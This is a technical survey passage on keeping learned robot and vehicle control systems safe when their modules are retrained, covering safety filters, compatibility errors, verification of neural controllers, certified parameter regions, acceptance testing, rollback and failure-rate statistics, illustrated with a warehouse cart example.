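Replacing a safety filter would affect a policy that never triggers it only if the new filter blocked actions that the old one passed. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies of this kind in *Learning When to Act*. Their policies choose an action and how long to wait before the next one, and a filter switches to a conventional controller when it predicts a dangerous state. Each intervention reduced the policy's reward by 100 points, while the other parts of the reward could add at most 18. Policies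 trained with the SAC algorithm never triggered the filter in tests on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simplified drone. The penalty was much larger relative to the other rewards than Hamilton and colleagues' 0.001, which may have helped, but the studies also differ in their tasks and algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Haroon and colleagues also report an experiment without the filter. The average wait between actions fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the pole on a cart and the drone strayed further from their targets. A measure of the drone's sideways deviation rose from 2.33 to 6.99. The experiment appears to compare policies trained with the filter and its penalty to policies trained without them, so it shows how much the filter contributed to training but not how a finished policy would perform if its filter were removed.

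Their robustness tests show that a policy that rarely needs its safety filter can start to need it when something other than the policy changes. One of their policies for the pole on a cart triggered the filter in almost no timesteps under normal conditions. When they made the moving parts 30% lighter, the filter intervened in 13.9% of timesteps, and the average wait fell by 37%. A finding that the policy didn't need its filter at the original mass would therefore not have held at the lower mass.

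### A more accurate perception network can make the cart less safe

The bound for filters doesn't help with perception network 2. Two filters often agree for a whole trip because both pass most proposals unchanged. But two perception networks usually give slightly different estimates for every image, so the trips diverge almost immediately and $d$ is close to 100%.

A retrained network can also affect several modules at once. Suppose perception network 1 always underestimates the distance to the shelves by 10 centimetres. During training, task policy 1 learned to keep an estimated distance of 40 centimetres, which was really 50. The safety critic learned to reject actions that would bring the estimate below 30 centimetres, or 40 in reality.

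The developers then train perception network 2, which has no such error. The task policy still steers for an estimated 40 centimetres, which is now the true distance, and the critic allows the cart to come as close as 30 centimetres. The new network passes its own test more easily than the old one. But the cart drives 10 centimetres closer to the shelves, and the filter doesn't correct this because its limit has moved by the same amount.

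*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as an upgrade that makes one module better but makes a module that uses its output worse, even after the second module is retrained. This definition is stricter than the cart example, where retraining can fix the problem because the task policy and critic can learn what the new estimates mean. The paper shows why retraining doesn't always help.

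### Why retraining the other module may not help

Let $v$ be an upstream model, such as a perception network, and $w$ a downstream model that uses its output. The error of the combination, $\ell(w \circ v)$, exceeds the error of the best possible system, $\ell(w^*)$, by the sum of three terms:

$$
\underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger}\circ v)-\ell(w^{*})}_{\text{upstream error}}
+\underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger}_{H}\circ v)-\ell(w^{\dagger}\circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}}
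+\underbrace{\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^{\dagger}_{H}\circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}} .
$$

Here $w^{\dagger}$ is the best possible model that uses $v$'s output, and $w^{\dagger}_{H}$ is the best one in the chosen class of downstream models. An upgrade can improve $v$ on its own test and still increase any of the terms.

Upstream error grows if the new upstream model loses information that the downstream model needs. For example, a network that tells dogs from cats might improve by giving every dog the same internal description, which would be useless to a model that identifies breeds. Approximation error grows if the new output requires a more complicated rule than the downstream model can represent. Estimation error grows if the downstream model can represent the rule but has too little training data to learn it.

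When developers keep the downstream model fixed, the last term also includes everything the model learned about the old network's errors. The cart's missing 10 centimetres are part of this term. Retraining the downstream model can reduce the term, but it can't restore information the new perception network discards.

Two upstream models can also have errors that cancel. Suppose one of the cart's networks estimates distance, another estimates speed, and both estimates are 10% too high. The cart divides distance by speed to get the time until it reaches a shelf, and the answer is correct. If the developers correct only the speed network, the time comes out 10% too long, so the cart brakes late. Wu, Guo and colleagues call the resulting loss a compatibility error, which arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on the current version of the other.

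### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu, Guo and colleagues tested this with a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One network compares the images from two cameras to estimate each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. A point's distance is inversely proportional to its disparity, so the system can convert the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two other networks use the cloud and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

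The old disparity network learned by minimising errors in distance, and the new one by minimising errors in disparity. The new network did better on the chosen test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the old one. The researchers retrained two detector designs for each network and scored them by average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The best possible score is 100.

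| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new network reduced disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but increased it from about 1.1 to 1.2 farther away, a trade-off that the average did not show. Most cars in the images were far away, so the higher error there made car detection worse.

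That can't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and Wu, Guo and colleagues suggest that noisier data from the distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity network raised the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 for Point-RCNN and from 44.1 to 46.1 for Frustum PointNet. The higher Point-RCNN score was still only about what it had been before the upgrade.

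The results don't include the variation between training runs, so the drop of about seven points for pedestrians is more convincing than the drops of about one point for cars. The experiment also used recorded images, so it didn't measure how missing a pedestrian would affect the images the vehicle captures next.

### When most results improve and some get worse

An upgrade can help on average and still break cases that used to work. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the photograph, a language model turns the words into possible captions, and a third model picks the best one. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. When people corrected the word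 list, the system produced a worse caption, about a person with glasses holding the bear. The language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person wearing them.

When Nushi and colleagues had people correct the detector's output for 1,000 images, the share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0%. But captions that had already been satisfactory became slightly worse on average, and correcting only the words for activities lowered the overall share to 57.1%. These losses matter more for a safety case than for a captioning system, because a safety case relies on particular situations that the old system handled correctly. A better average doesn't show that the new system still handles them.

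Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace the problem to missing specifications. In a tax program, every part has a correct output for each input. If a programmer corrects one part and the final result gets worse, another part must already have contained a bug. A learned model has no specification of the correct output for every input, and it may learn to compensate for common mistakes in the data it receives. Researchers call this mutual dependence entanglement. Kästner and colleagues note that the captioning system has only three learned models, whereas Baidu's self-driving system Apollo has 18.

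### Keeping a new module compatible with the old ones

Wu, Guo and colleagues suggest restricting the form of a model's output so that upgrades change it less. One way is to calibrate a classifier by adjusting its confidence scores to match how often it is right. Another suggestion is positive-congruent training, which discourages a new model from making mistakes on examples the old one got right.

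Positive-congruent training would address the captions that became worse, but not the cart's lost clearance, because perception network 2 made no new mistakes. The task policy and critic relied on an old mistake that the new network had stopped making. If the developers know about the 10-centimetre error, they can subtract 10 centimetres from every new estimate before passing it to those two modules. The correction is harder if the old error varied with lighting or distance.

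Alternatively, the developers can train the task policy and the critic with many different perception errors, so that neither learns to rely on a particular one. Haroon and colleagues' results offer some support by analogy. The policies that were sensitive to a change in mass lost that sensitivity when training varied the mass by up to 40%, with almost no loss of performance under normal conditions. Wu, Yang and colleagues similarly had each robot play some of its training games against earlier versions of the policies. The cart's developers could train the task policy with several versions of the filter.

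Varied training probably reduces performance more for perception than it did for mass. A policy that has to stay at least 40 centimetres from the shelves, whether the estimates are 10 centimetres too high or too low, must aim for an estimated distance of 50 centimetres. With a perfectly accurate network, it would then keep 10 centimetres more clearance than it needed, and a narrow aisle might not have room for that.

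## Can a proof about the old network be carried over to the retrained one?

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no test reached. But the proof concerns one particular set of weights, and retraining replaces them. The developers can then prove everything again or arrange the retraining so that part of the old proof still applies.

### What a proof about a neural controller covers

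The simplest kind of proof gives output bounds. The developers choose a lower and an upper limit for each input, which together define a box, and a program called a verifier computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in that box. For the cart, a proof about the task policy alone might establish that the policy never proposes more than half a metre per second when the estimated distance to a person is below two metres.

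Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a leading verifier finds such bounds. It expresses the property as $F(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in the box. It then works through the network's operations and encloses each nonlinear one between two linear functions, one below it and one above. Combining these gives a linear function that lies below $F$ throughout the box:

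$$
F(x) \ \ge\ a^{\top}x + b .
$$

A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the minimum is easy to compute. If it is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where the linear functions fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Output bounds don't determine where the machine goes over time. For that, developers need a proof about the closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. One tool is a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that satisfies three conditions for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

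$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{in every starting state,}\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{in every unsafe state,}\\
B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) &\le \lambda\,B(x) && \text{in every state that is not unsafe.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The machine starts with $B \le 0$, and the third condition keeps $B \le 0$ at every later step, so the machine never enters an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function is used to prove instead that the machine settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In both cases, the verifier checks inequalities over a region of states.

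The third condition depends on the controller's weights through $\pi$. Changing even one weight in the sixth decimal place gives a different function, and the old proof doesn't establish the inequality for it. In practice, the inequality usually holds with some margin, and developers can try to work out how much the weights can change within that margin.

### A controller with one weight

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The cart must stay within half a metre of the centre line of an aisle. Let $x$ be its offset from the line in metres. At each step the controller moves the cart sideways by $-wx$, where $w$ is its only weight, and the uneven floor adds a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.2 metres in either direction. The next offset is

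$$
x' = x - wx + d = (1-w)\,x + d .
$$

If the cart starts a step within half a metre of the line, its next offset is at most $0.5\,|1-w| + 0.2$. This bound is at most 0.5 exactly when $w$ is between 0.4 and 1.6. That interval is a certified parameter region, and a controller with any weight inside it needs no new proof.

Suppose the old weight was 1. If retraining produces 1.2, the developers can accept it immediately. If it produces 1.9, the cart could swing from 0.5 metres on one side of the line to 0.65 on the other, so they replace 1.9 with the nearest certified value, 1.6.

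Nobody can solve such an inequality by hand for a network with thousands of weights. A common substitute is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and calculates with the ranges. The result is always safe to rely on, but it may be far too pessimistic. With $w = 1$, both $x$ and $wx$ range from −0.5 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between −1 and 1, and the next offset between −1.2 and 1.2. The true range is −0.2 to 0.2. The estimate is too wide because the method treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could take different values. The form $(1-w)x + d$, in which $x$ occurs once, gives the exact range. In a deep network, each input reaches the output along many paths, and these overestimates accumulate.

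The certified region also depends on the other modules. So far the controller has received the true offset. If the perception network's estimate can be wrong by up to $e$ metres, the largest possible next offset becomes $0.5\,|1-w| + we + 0.2$.

| Weight $w$ | Perception error $e$ | Largest next offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old) | 0 (old) | 0.20 m |
| 1.5 (new) | 0 (old) | 0.45 m |
| 1 (old) | 0.1 (new) | 0.30 m |
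| 1.5 (new) | 0.1 (new) | 0.60 m |

One team retrains the controller while another retrains the perception network, and each proves its new module safe with the other team's old one. Both proofs are correct, but the cart can still go past the limit when the two new modules run together.

The teams can avoid this by agreeing on both limits in advance. If the perception error can be up to 0.1 metres, the certified region for the weight shrinks to between 0.5 and about 1.33. Any weight in that range is safe with any perception network that stays within the error limit, so both teams can retrain whenever they like, but the controller can change less.

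### Keeping the new weights inside a certified region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply this idea to whole networks. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set $T$ of parameter settings that contains the current one and satisfies

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T ,
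$$

where $\varphi$ measures the error of a network with parameters $\theta'$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. In their experiments, the average of $\varphi$ is the share of wrong answers on the old task. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the old task.
2. Give every weight an interval around its current value, so that the intervals together form a box.
3. Use interval arithmetic to bound the worst error that any setting in the box could have on a set of held-out examples. This takes about four times as much computation as running the network normally.
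4. Widen the intervals by gradient steps, with a penalty whenever the worst error exceeds $\delta$, and check the final box separately.
5. Retrain on the new data by any method, and move each weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

The last step is called projection. Since every setting in the box meets the requirement, the guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm. After another task, the developers compute a second box and keep the weights inside the overlap of the two boxes.

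The requirement concerns the average error over all inputs the network may encounter, but the developers have only $N$ examples. If errors lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives the guarantee with confidence $1-\beta$ as long as the worst error on the examples is at most

$$
\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} .
$$

With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the box's error rate on the examples can therefore be at most 3.5%. That is workable for a classifier, but the cart's limit is one failure per 100,000 decisions. Reducing the correction to that size would take about 23 billion examples, although bounds designed for rare events need far fewer.

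A larger obstacle for controllers is that the examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will encounter. A retrained task policy can change that distribution even if every new weight stays inside the box. A certified region for a controller must guarantee the property for every state in some set of states, as in the one-weight example, not just on average over recorded states.

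Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, where this problem doesn't arise. The method was usually competitive with training methods that offer no guarantee. But the box can leave the network too little freedom to learn. In one experiment, a network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more without being told which pair an image came from. Inside an ordinary certified box, it reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits. The optimisation had mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, so a box could be large and still leave little room to learn.

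Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a little data from the new task to decide which weights needed room to change, compared with 39% at best without such data. The cart's developers often know what the next retraining will be for, so they might be able to collect such data before they compute the box. The extra computing time is manageable, since training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds without it.

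### Keeping the steps of the old proof

An earlier method keeps intermediate results from the old proof as well as its conclusion. When a verifier bounds a network's output, it also computes a range for every neuron. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store these ranges as a certificate. For the certificate to hold, each layer must map inputs within their ranges to outputs within the next set of ranges, and the final set must imply the property. After retraining, a checker can test each layer separately against the stored ranges instead of verifying the whole network again.

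One example is a network for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the aircraft collision avoidance system. The network scores five advisories and picks the one with the highest score. In a certain range of encounters, it must never pick "no conflict". The stored ranges show that in these encounters the score for "no conflict" is at most 1.75, while the score for a weak right turn is at least 2.04. Retraining can therefore shift the scores somewhat without breaking the property.

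Pham and Sun retrain the network on a different range of encounters and protect the old property in three ways. They add a few artificial examples from the protected range, labelled by the old network. They penalise weight changes that exceed what the stored ranges allow. After each pass through the data, they repair any broken certificate by loosening the ranges locally where the chain of implications permits it and by adjusting weights. The examples and the penalty only make the property more likely to survive, so the proof depends on the repair step. The method preserved all of the verified properties across networks trained on four datasets, whereas ordinary continual learning often lost some.

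Each preserved property concerns one network's outputs for given inputs. Such a property can still support a proof about the whole cart through the assume-guarantee rule, for instance if the proof about the brakes assumes only that the task policy proposes low speeds near people.

### Proving only the part of the state space that changed

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, work directly with the closed loop. They start with a controller that has a valid barrier certificate, which is itself a neural network. A new obstacle then appears, and the certificate doesn't exclude it. They draw a box around the obstacle and leave the policy and the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside, they look for a new local certificate in up to three stages:

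1. They keep the existing policy and recompute only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate is linear in those weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
2. If no solution exists, they also adjust the policy inside the box, using the remaining violation as the training loss.
3. If that fails too, they train a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

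They then have to join the two certificates. The machine may cross into the box with the old certificate in force and continue with the new one. To keep the induction going, they require

$$
\alpha \max_{\text{just after entry}} B_{\text{new}} \ \le\ \lambda \min_{\text{just before entry}} B ,
$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor, and they impose a matching condition for leaving the box. Outside the box, the old proof stands.

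Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control problems, making 20 cases. Local repair succeeded in all 20, and its first stage was enough in 15. After the first two obstacles, each repair took between 11 and 86 seconds, including verification. Retraining the policy and certificate from scratch succeeded within the two-hour limit in only three cases. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three cases, where it ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. The failures of full retraining are more informative because they suggest that the main benefit of keeping an old certificate may be having one at all, since training a new controller doesn't ensure that developers can find a certificate for it.

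The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original policy. When the researchers shrank the box to 60% of its usual size for the third obstacle, all three stages failed on all four problems.

In these experiments the environment changed, but nobody retrained a module separately. The cart's developers could still use the same construction for their new aisle by letting task policy 2 drive there and keeping task policy 1 everywhere else. The proof for the old aisles would remain valid, and they would have to prove safety only in the new aisle and at its entrance. If they instead retrained a single network for all routes, none of the old proof would carry over automatically.

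This method assumes that the developers have an accurate model of the machine's motion and that the controller receives the true state. It does not cover perception errors or differences between the model and the machine, although developers who know the bounds on these errors could enlarge the unsafe region to allow for them. The method checks its inequalities on a grid, with a safety margin for the gaps between grid points. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six.

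### Reusing certificates between connected vehicles

If several controllers affect one another, each can have its own certificate. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, study platoons of vehicles, formations of drones, and electrical microgrids. They want to prove string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Each vehicle $i$ has a function $V_i$ that measures how far it is from its desired state, and must satisfy

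$$
V_i(x_i') \ \le\ \sum_{j} \gamma_{ij}\, V_j(x_j) + \psi\,|d_i| , \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1-\varepsilon .
$$

The sums run over vehicle $i$ and the neighbours it reacts to, $x_i'$ is vehicle $i$'s next state, and $d_i$ is the outside disturbance. The weights $\gamma_{ij}$ add up to less than 1, so without new disturbances, the largest $V_i$ in the platoon shrinks at every step, however many vehicles there are.

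This structure suits separate retraining because the controller of vehicle 3 appears only in the inequality for vehicle 3. If developers retrain that controller and the old $V_3$ still satisfies the inequality, $V_3$ works as a contract with the neighbours, and the developers don't have to check any other vehicle. If the new controller needs a different $V_3$, they also have to check the vehicles that react to vehicle 3.

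Zhou and colleagues tested two other forms of reuse. In the first, they attached five vehicles to the back of a verified platoon of five. Each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, so the new vehicles don't affect the front five, whose certificates remain valid. Verification time fell from 236 to 61 seconds. But training took most of the total time, which fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds, less than the variation between runs. In the second, they added one drone to a formation of three, and the total time roughly halved, from 706 to 360 seconds.

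This saving depends on influence running in one direction, whereas the cart's perception network and task policy affect each other.

In the second test, vehicles with the same dynamics, the same controller and equivalent positions in the network shared a certificate, so the verifier needed to check only one vehicle of each kind. A platoon of 50 took 1,108 seconds, about the same as a platoon of 10, whereas training and verifying all 50 vehicles in full exceeded the four-hour limit. Separate retraining would erode this advantage, because a vehicle with its own version of the controller could no longer share the others' certificate and would need its own check.

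The resulting controllers prevented disturbances from growing. Under a strong, slow disturbance, the original learned policy amplified speed errors by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the certified one kept the factor just below 1. String stability alone doesn't rule out collisions, so collision avoidance would need a separate proof.

One of their theorems also helps to compute certified parameter regions. Suppose the next state depends linearly on some parameters and each $V_i$ is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. Then proving the inequality at the corners of a parameter region proves it throughout the region. Zhou and colleagues use this for vehicles whose dynamics differ slightly. The same reasoning applies to retraining the last layer of a controller if the machine's motion is linear in the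 control action. In the one-weight example, the developers would need to check only $w = 0.4$ and $w = 1.6$. Checking every corner becomes impractical with many weights, because a box over 20 weights already has about a million corners.

### A gate that every retrained controller must pass

If a new proof is cheap enough, developers may not need the old one. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, propose a certification gate for machines with linear dynamics. They write the controller as

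$$
\eta = \phi(W\eta + Uy + b), \qquad u = Ky + V\eta + d ,
$$

where $y$ is the measurement, $u$ is the action, $\eta$ contains the values of the hidden neurons, and $\phi$ is the activation function. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. Since $\eta$ appears on both sides of the first equation, training keeps the entries of $W$ small enough to ensure exactly one solution.

After each training run, the developers fix the weights and look for a positive definite matrix $P$ and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with no negative entries such that

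$$
F^{\top} P F - \rho^2 X^{\top} P X + M_{\Lambda} \ \preceq\ 0 .
$$

Here $F$ computes the next state from the current state and the hidden values, $X$ picks out the current state, and $M_\Lambda$ encodes what is known about the activation function. For example, the output of the common ReLU function lies between zero and its input. If such matrices exist, $x^{\top}Px$ falls to at most $\rho^2$ times its previous value at every step, for a chosen $\rho$ below 1, and the machine settles at its target from any starting state. With the weights fixed, finding $P$ and $\Lambda$ is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The developers accept the controller only if a solution exists. Otherwise they retrain it with a penalty for violating the inequality, or start again from a linear controller that already has a certificate.

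The guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller was trained, so the gate works for any retraining. The gate can reject stable controllers, though, because the inequality is sufficient for stability but not necessary. It also requires stability from every starting state, which is impossible for some machines. One of Calafiore and El Ghaoui's examples is the machine $x' = 1.5x + u$ with $u$ between −1 and 1. If $x$ is above 2, even the strongest correction leaves the machine farther from its target than before. For such machines, developers have to prove safety within a limited region instead.

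The gate can also be used to define a certified parameter region. Suppose the developers keep $P$ and $\Lambda$ from the old controller and vary only the weights. For ReLU networks, the left side of the inequality is then convex in the weights, so the controllers that satisfy it form a convex set. Developers could project a retrained controller onto this set, much as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project onto a box. The guarantee would then cover the closed loop and wouldn't depend on which states the new controller visits.

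### How far current verifiers reach

The methods differ in the networks they have handled and in how much of the system their proofs cover.

| Method | Network | Assumed dynamics | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified region (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | Two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one dense layer; only the final layers of larger networks | None | One classifier |
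| Stored ranges (Pham and Sun) | Six hidden layers of 50 neurons in the aircraft example | None | One network's outputs |
| Local repair (Lv and colleagues) | Size not stated | Known and free of randomness | Closed loop, given the true state |
| Certificate for each vehicle (Zhou and colleagues) | Three layers, 64 neurons wide | Learned model with a bounded error | Closed loop of all the vehicles |
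| Certification gate (Calafiore and El Ghaoui) | Two hidden neurons in the worked example | Known and linear | Closed loop of one controller and its machine |

In the three closed-loop methods, the proof assumes that everything outside the retrained controller stays fixed or within stated bounds. If the developers change the sensors or the machine itself, they have to recheck those assumptions.

The networks are small partly because interval bounds, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note, become looser as networks get deeper and wider. The early layers contribute most to this looseness, so their certified intervals can become so narrow that these layers are effectively frozen. For large image and language models, the researchers therefore certified only the final layers and left the rest unchanged. The method gives little help to a developer who has to retrain the early layers, for instance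 because of a new camera.

Verification also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Li and colleagues write that older methods, which solve the constraints exactly or require polynomials, typically scale poorly and make little use of graphics processors. Their verifier is much faster and accepts more kinds of functions, but it still has to split boxes when its bounds are too loose. Halving the range of every input once gives four boxes for two inputs, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for the simulated car with 72 sensor readings on which Oh and colleagues tested their filters. The verifier often avoids most of this work by splitting only where it needs to, but it is not guaranteed to finish.

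If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown". When the old controller passed and the retrained one comes back "unknown", developers can't tell from that result alone whether the new controller is unsafe or just as safe but harder to prove safe.

None of these methods proves that a camera-based perception network estimates distances correctly, so a closed-loop proof for the cart would have to assume a limit on the perception error, like the 0.1 metres in the one-weight example. The developers would have to support that number with tests.

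## How much can tests and rollback show when there is no proof?

When developers can't get a proof, they have to decide from an acceptance test whether a retrained module may replace the version in use. They can also monitor the new version after release and restore the old one if it does worse, which is called rollback. Because rollback happens after release, it can only shorten the time a bad module is in use, whereas an acceptance test can prevent its release.

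### Testing and rolling back a robot's skills

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) evaluated both tests and rollback on simulated robot arms. In their main task, two arms insert a peg into a hole. Four learned modules take turns controlling the arms, and the system retrains them in rounds while the planner above them stays fixed. In practice, control passed to the next module on a timer, about every 62 timesteps.

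After each round, the acceptance test runs the candidate modules and the current ones for 30 new episodes each. The candidate is deployed only if its average reward is no more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback rule deploys every candidate, then restores the previous version if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

To create known regressions, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of all four modules in rounds 5, 8 and 11 of 13. With four random seeds, this gave 12 regressions for each release rule.

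| Release rule | Regressions caught | Average drop in reward at a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Release every candidate | – | 14.5% |
| Acceptance test | 12 of 12, before release | None |
| Rollback | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% |

The perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers chose enough noise to push the candidates well past the 10% margin. The measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%. The test also rejected 22.5% of the candidates without added noise. That rate was 0% for two seeds, 40% for a third and 50% for the fourth. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a module worse.

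All three of rollback's misses came from one run, where reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, each within the 15% tolerance. In a follow-up with weaker noise, the rule never triggered on clean versions or on the mildest regressions, including some that reduced reward by more than 10%.

Both rules compare a new version only with recent ones, so small losses can accumulate. If each of seven successive releases earns 10% less reward than the one before, they can all pass the acceptance test, but the last earns less than half the original reward. Developers can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version.

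A similar check helps when the changing part is a program. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI models revised a robot's control code, and keeping their edits without a regression check lowered success on one set of test tasks.

### What the reward did not measure

Both rules from Qin and colleagues measure reward, not safety. In the worked example with the cart, task policy 2 might deliver goods faster than task policy 1 and earn more reward, even though five times as many unsafe actions reach the motors. A safety test therefore has to count the unsafe actions that reach the motors separately from reward.

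The acceptance test runs all the modules together, which the cart's developers need. Qin and colleagues trained each module alone on the whole task, always from the standard starting position, but during evaluation a module took over wherever the previous one had left the arms. The modules inserted the peg at some point in 28% of episodes, but on average they still had it in place at the end of only 2.3% of those. A single policy with the same total training kept the peg in place in 73.4% of the episodes where it had inserted it.

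The researchers then let whichever module inserted the peg keep control. In an evaluation of the final modules, this raised the share of lasting insertions from 6.9% to 57.1% without changing the modules. Testing each module alone couldn't have revealed the loss, because it occurred at the handover.

Rollback can create an untested combination too. Suppose the developers release task policy 2, then train filter 2 on its near misses. If they later restore only task policy 1, the cart runs versions 1, 1, 2, which they may never have tested. Restoring a complete earlier release is safer.

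### A filter that scored well by stopping the robot

Qin and colleagues also built a safety filter, which they call a shield. It applied fixed rules to each proposed action, including a speed limit, workspace boundaries and a zone the arm had to stay out of. They tested it on six tasks by inserting unsafe actions, running 50 episodes per task with the filter on and 50 with it off.

On the five tasks with one arm, the filter cut violations by 98% to 100%, but the robot completed no task with the filter on. Without the filter, the robot succeeded only on the two-armed task, and only 2.0% of the time, so the success rates alone are weak evidence against the filter. Much stronger evidence is that the filter replaced the entire action with zeros on 75% to 100% of timesteps, depending on the task.

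There were two faults behind this:

- The keep-out zone lay in the middle of the workspace. The filter added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, which produced a square 26 centimetres wide that the arm had to cross to do its work.
- The original evaluation program never gave the filter the arm's position. The filter used a default position of zero, which lay inside the forbidden square, and blocked every action.

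The tests with unsafe actions used the arm's real position, and the robot still barely moved, so the badly placed zone was enough to stop it. On the two-armed task, the filter cut violations by only 34.9% because it tracked just the first arm.

The original evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. A filter that blocked every action would score best on these measures. Qin and colleagues conclude that an acceptance criterion needs evidence both that the filter acts and that the robot still works. They also recommend checking that the filter lets a known good movement through before testing it with bad ones, and that it receives the robot's actual state.

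Retraining could cause the same problem in a learned filter. If the cart's developers train filter 2 mostly on near misses, it may learn to reject nearly everything close to a shelf. Its acceptance test should therefore include deliveries as well as dangerous proposals, and some recorded safe trips that it must not change.

### How many episodes without a failure are enough?

Thirty episodes can reveal a large drop in average reward, but they say little about rare failures. If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

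$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.
$$

For $n = 30$, the bound is about 9.5%. A cart that collides on one trip in 50 would complete 30 trips without a collision 55% of the time. Solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free episodes needed to establish a lower rate.

| Failure rate to establish, at most | Failure-free episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
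| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The cart's limit in the worked example was one failure per 100,000 decisions. At ten decisions per second, 299,572 decisions take a little over eight hours. These decisions are far from independent, because a cart that is too close to a shelf now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. The test also has to include people, routes and lighting in realistic proportions, which eight hours in one warehouse may not provide.

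Average US drivers have a death rate of about one per 100 million miles. An autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, according to a calculation cited by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many acceptable modules. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 episodes and a module fails once in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. A module ten times safer than the limit passes 74% of the time. Developers can reject fewer acceptable modules by permitting a few failures, but the test then needs more episodes.

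### Repeated releases and repeated looks

The 95% confidence applies to a single test. Suppose the developers test 20 unacceptable candidates over several years, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$
1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .
$$

To keep the overall chance of passing an unacceptable candidate at 5%, each test may pass one only 0.26% of the time. For a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 episodes, each candidate must then complete almost 6,000 episodes without a failure, about twice as many as before. The same calculation applies if the developers want only one release but keep retraining and testing until a candidate passes.

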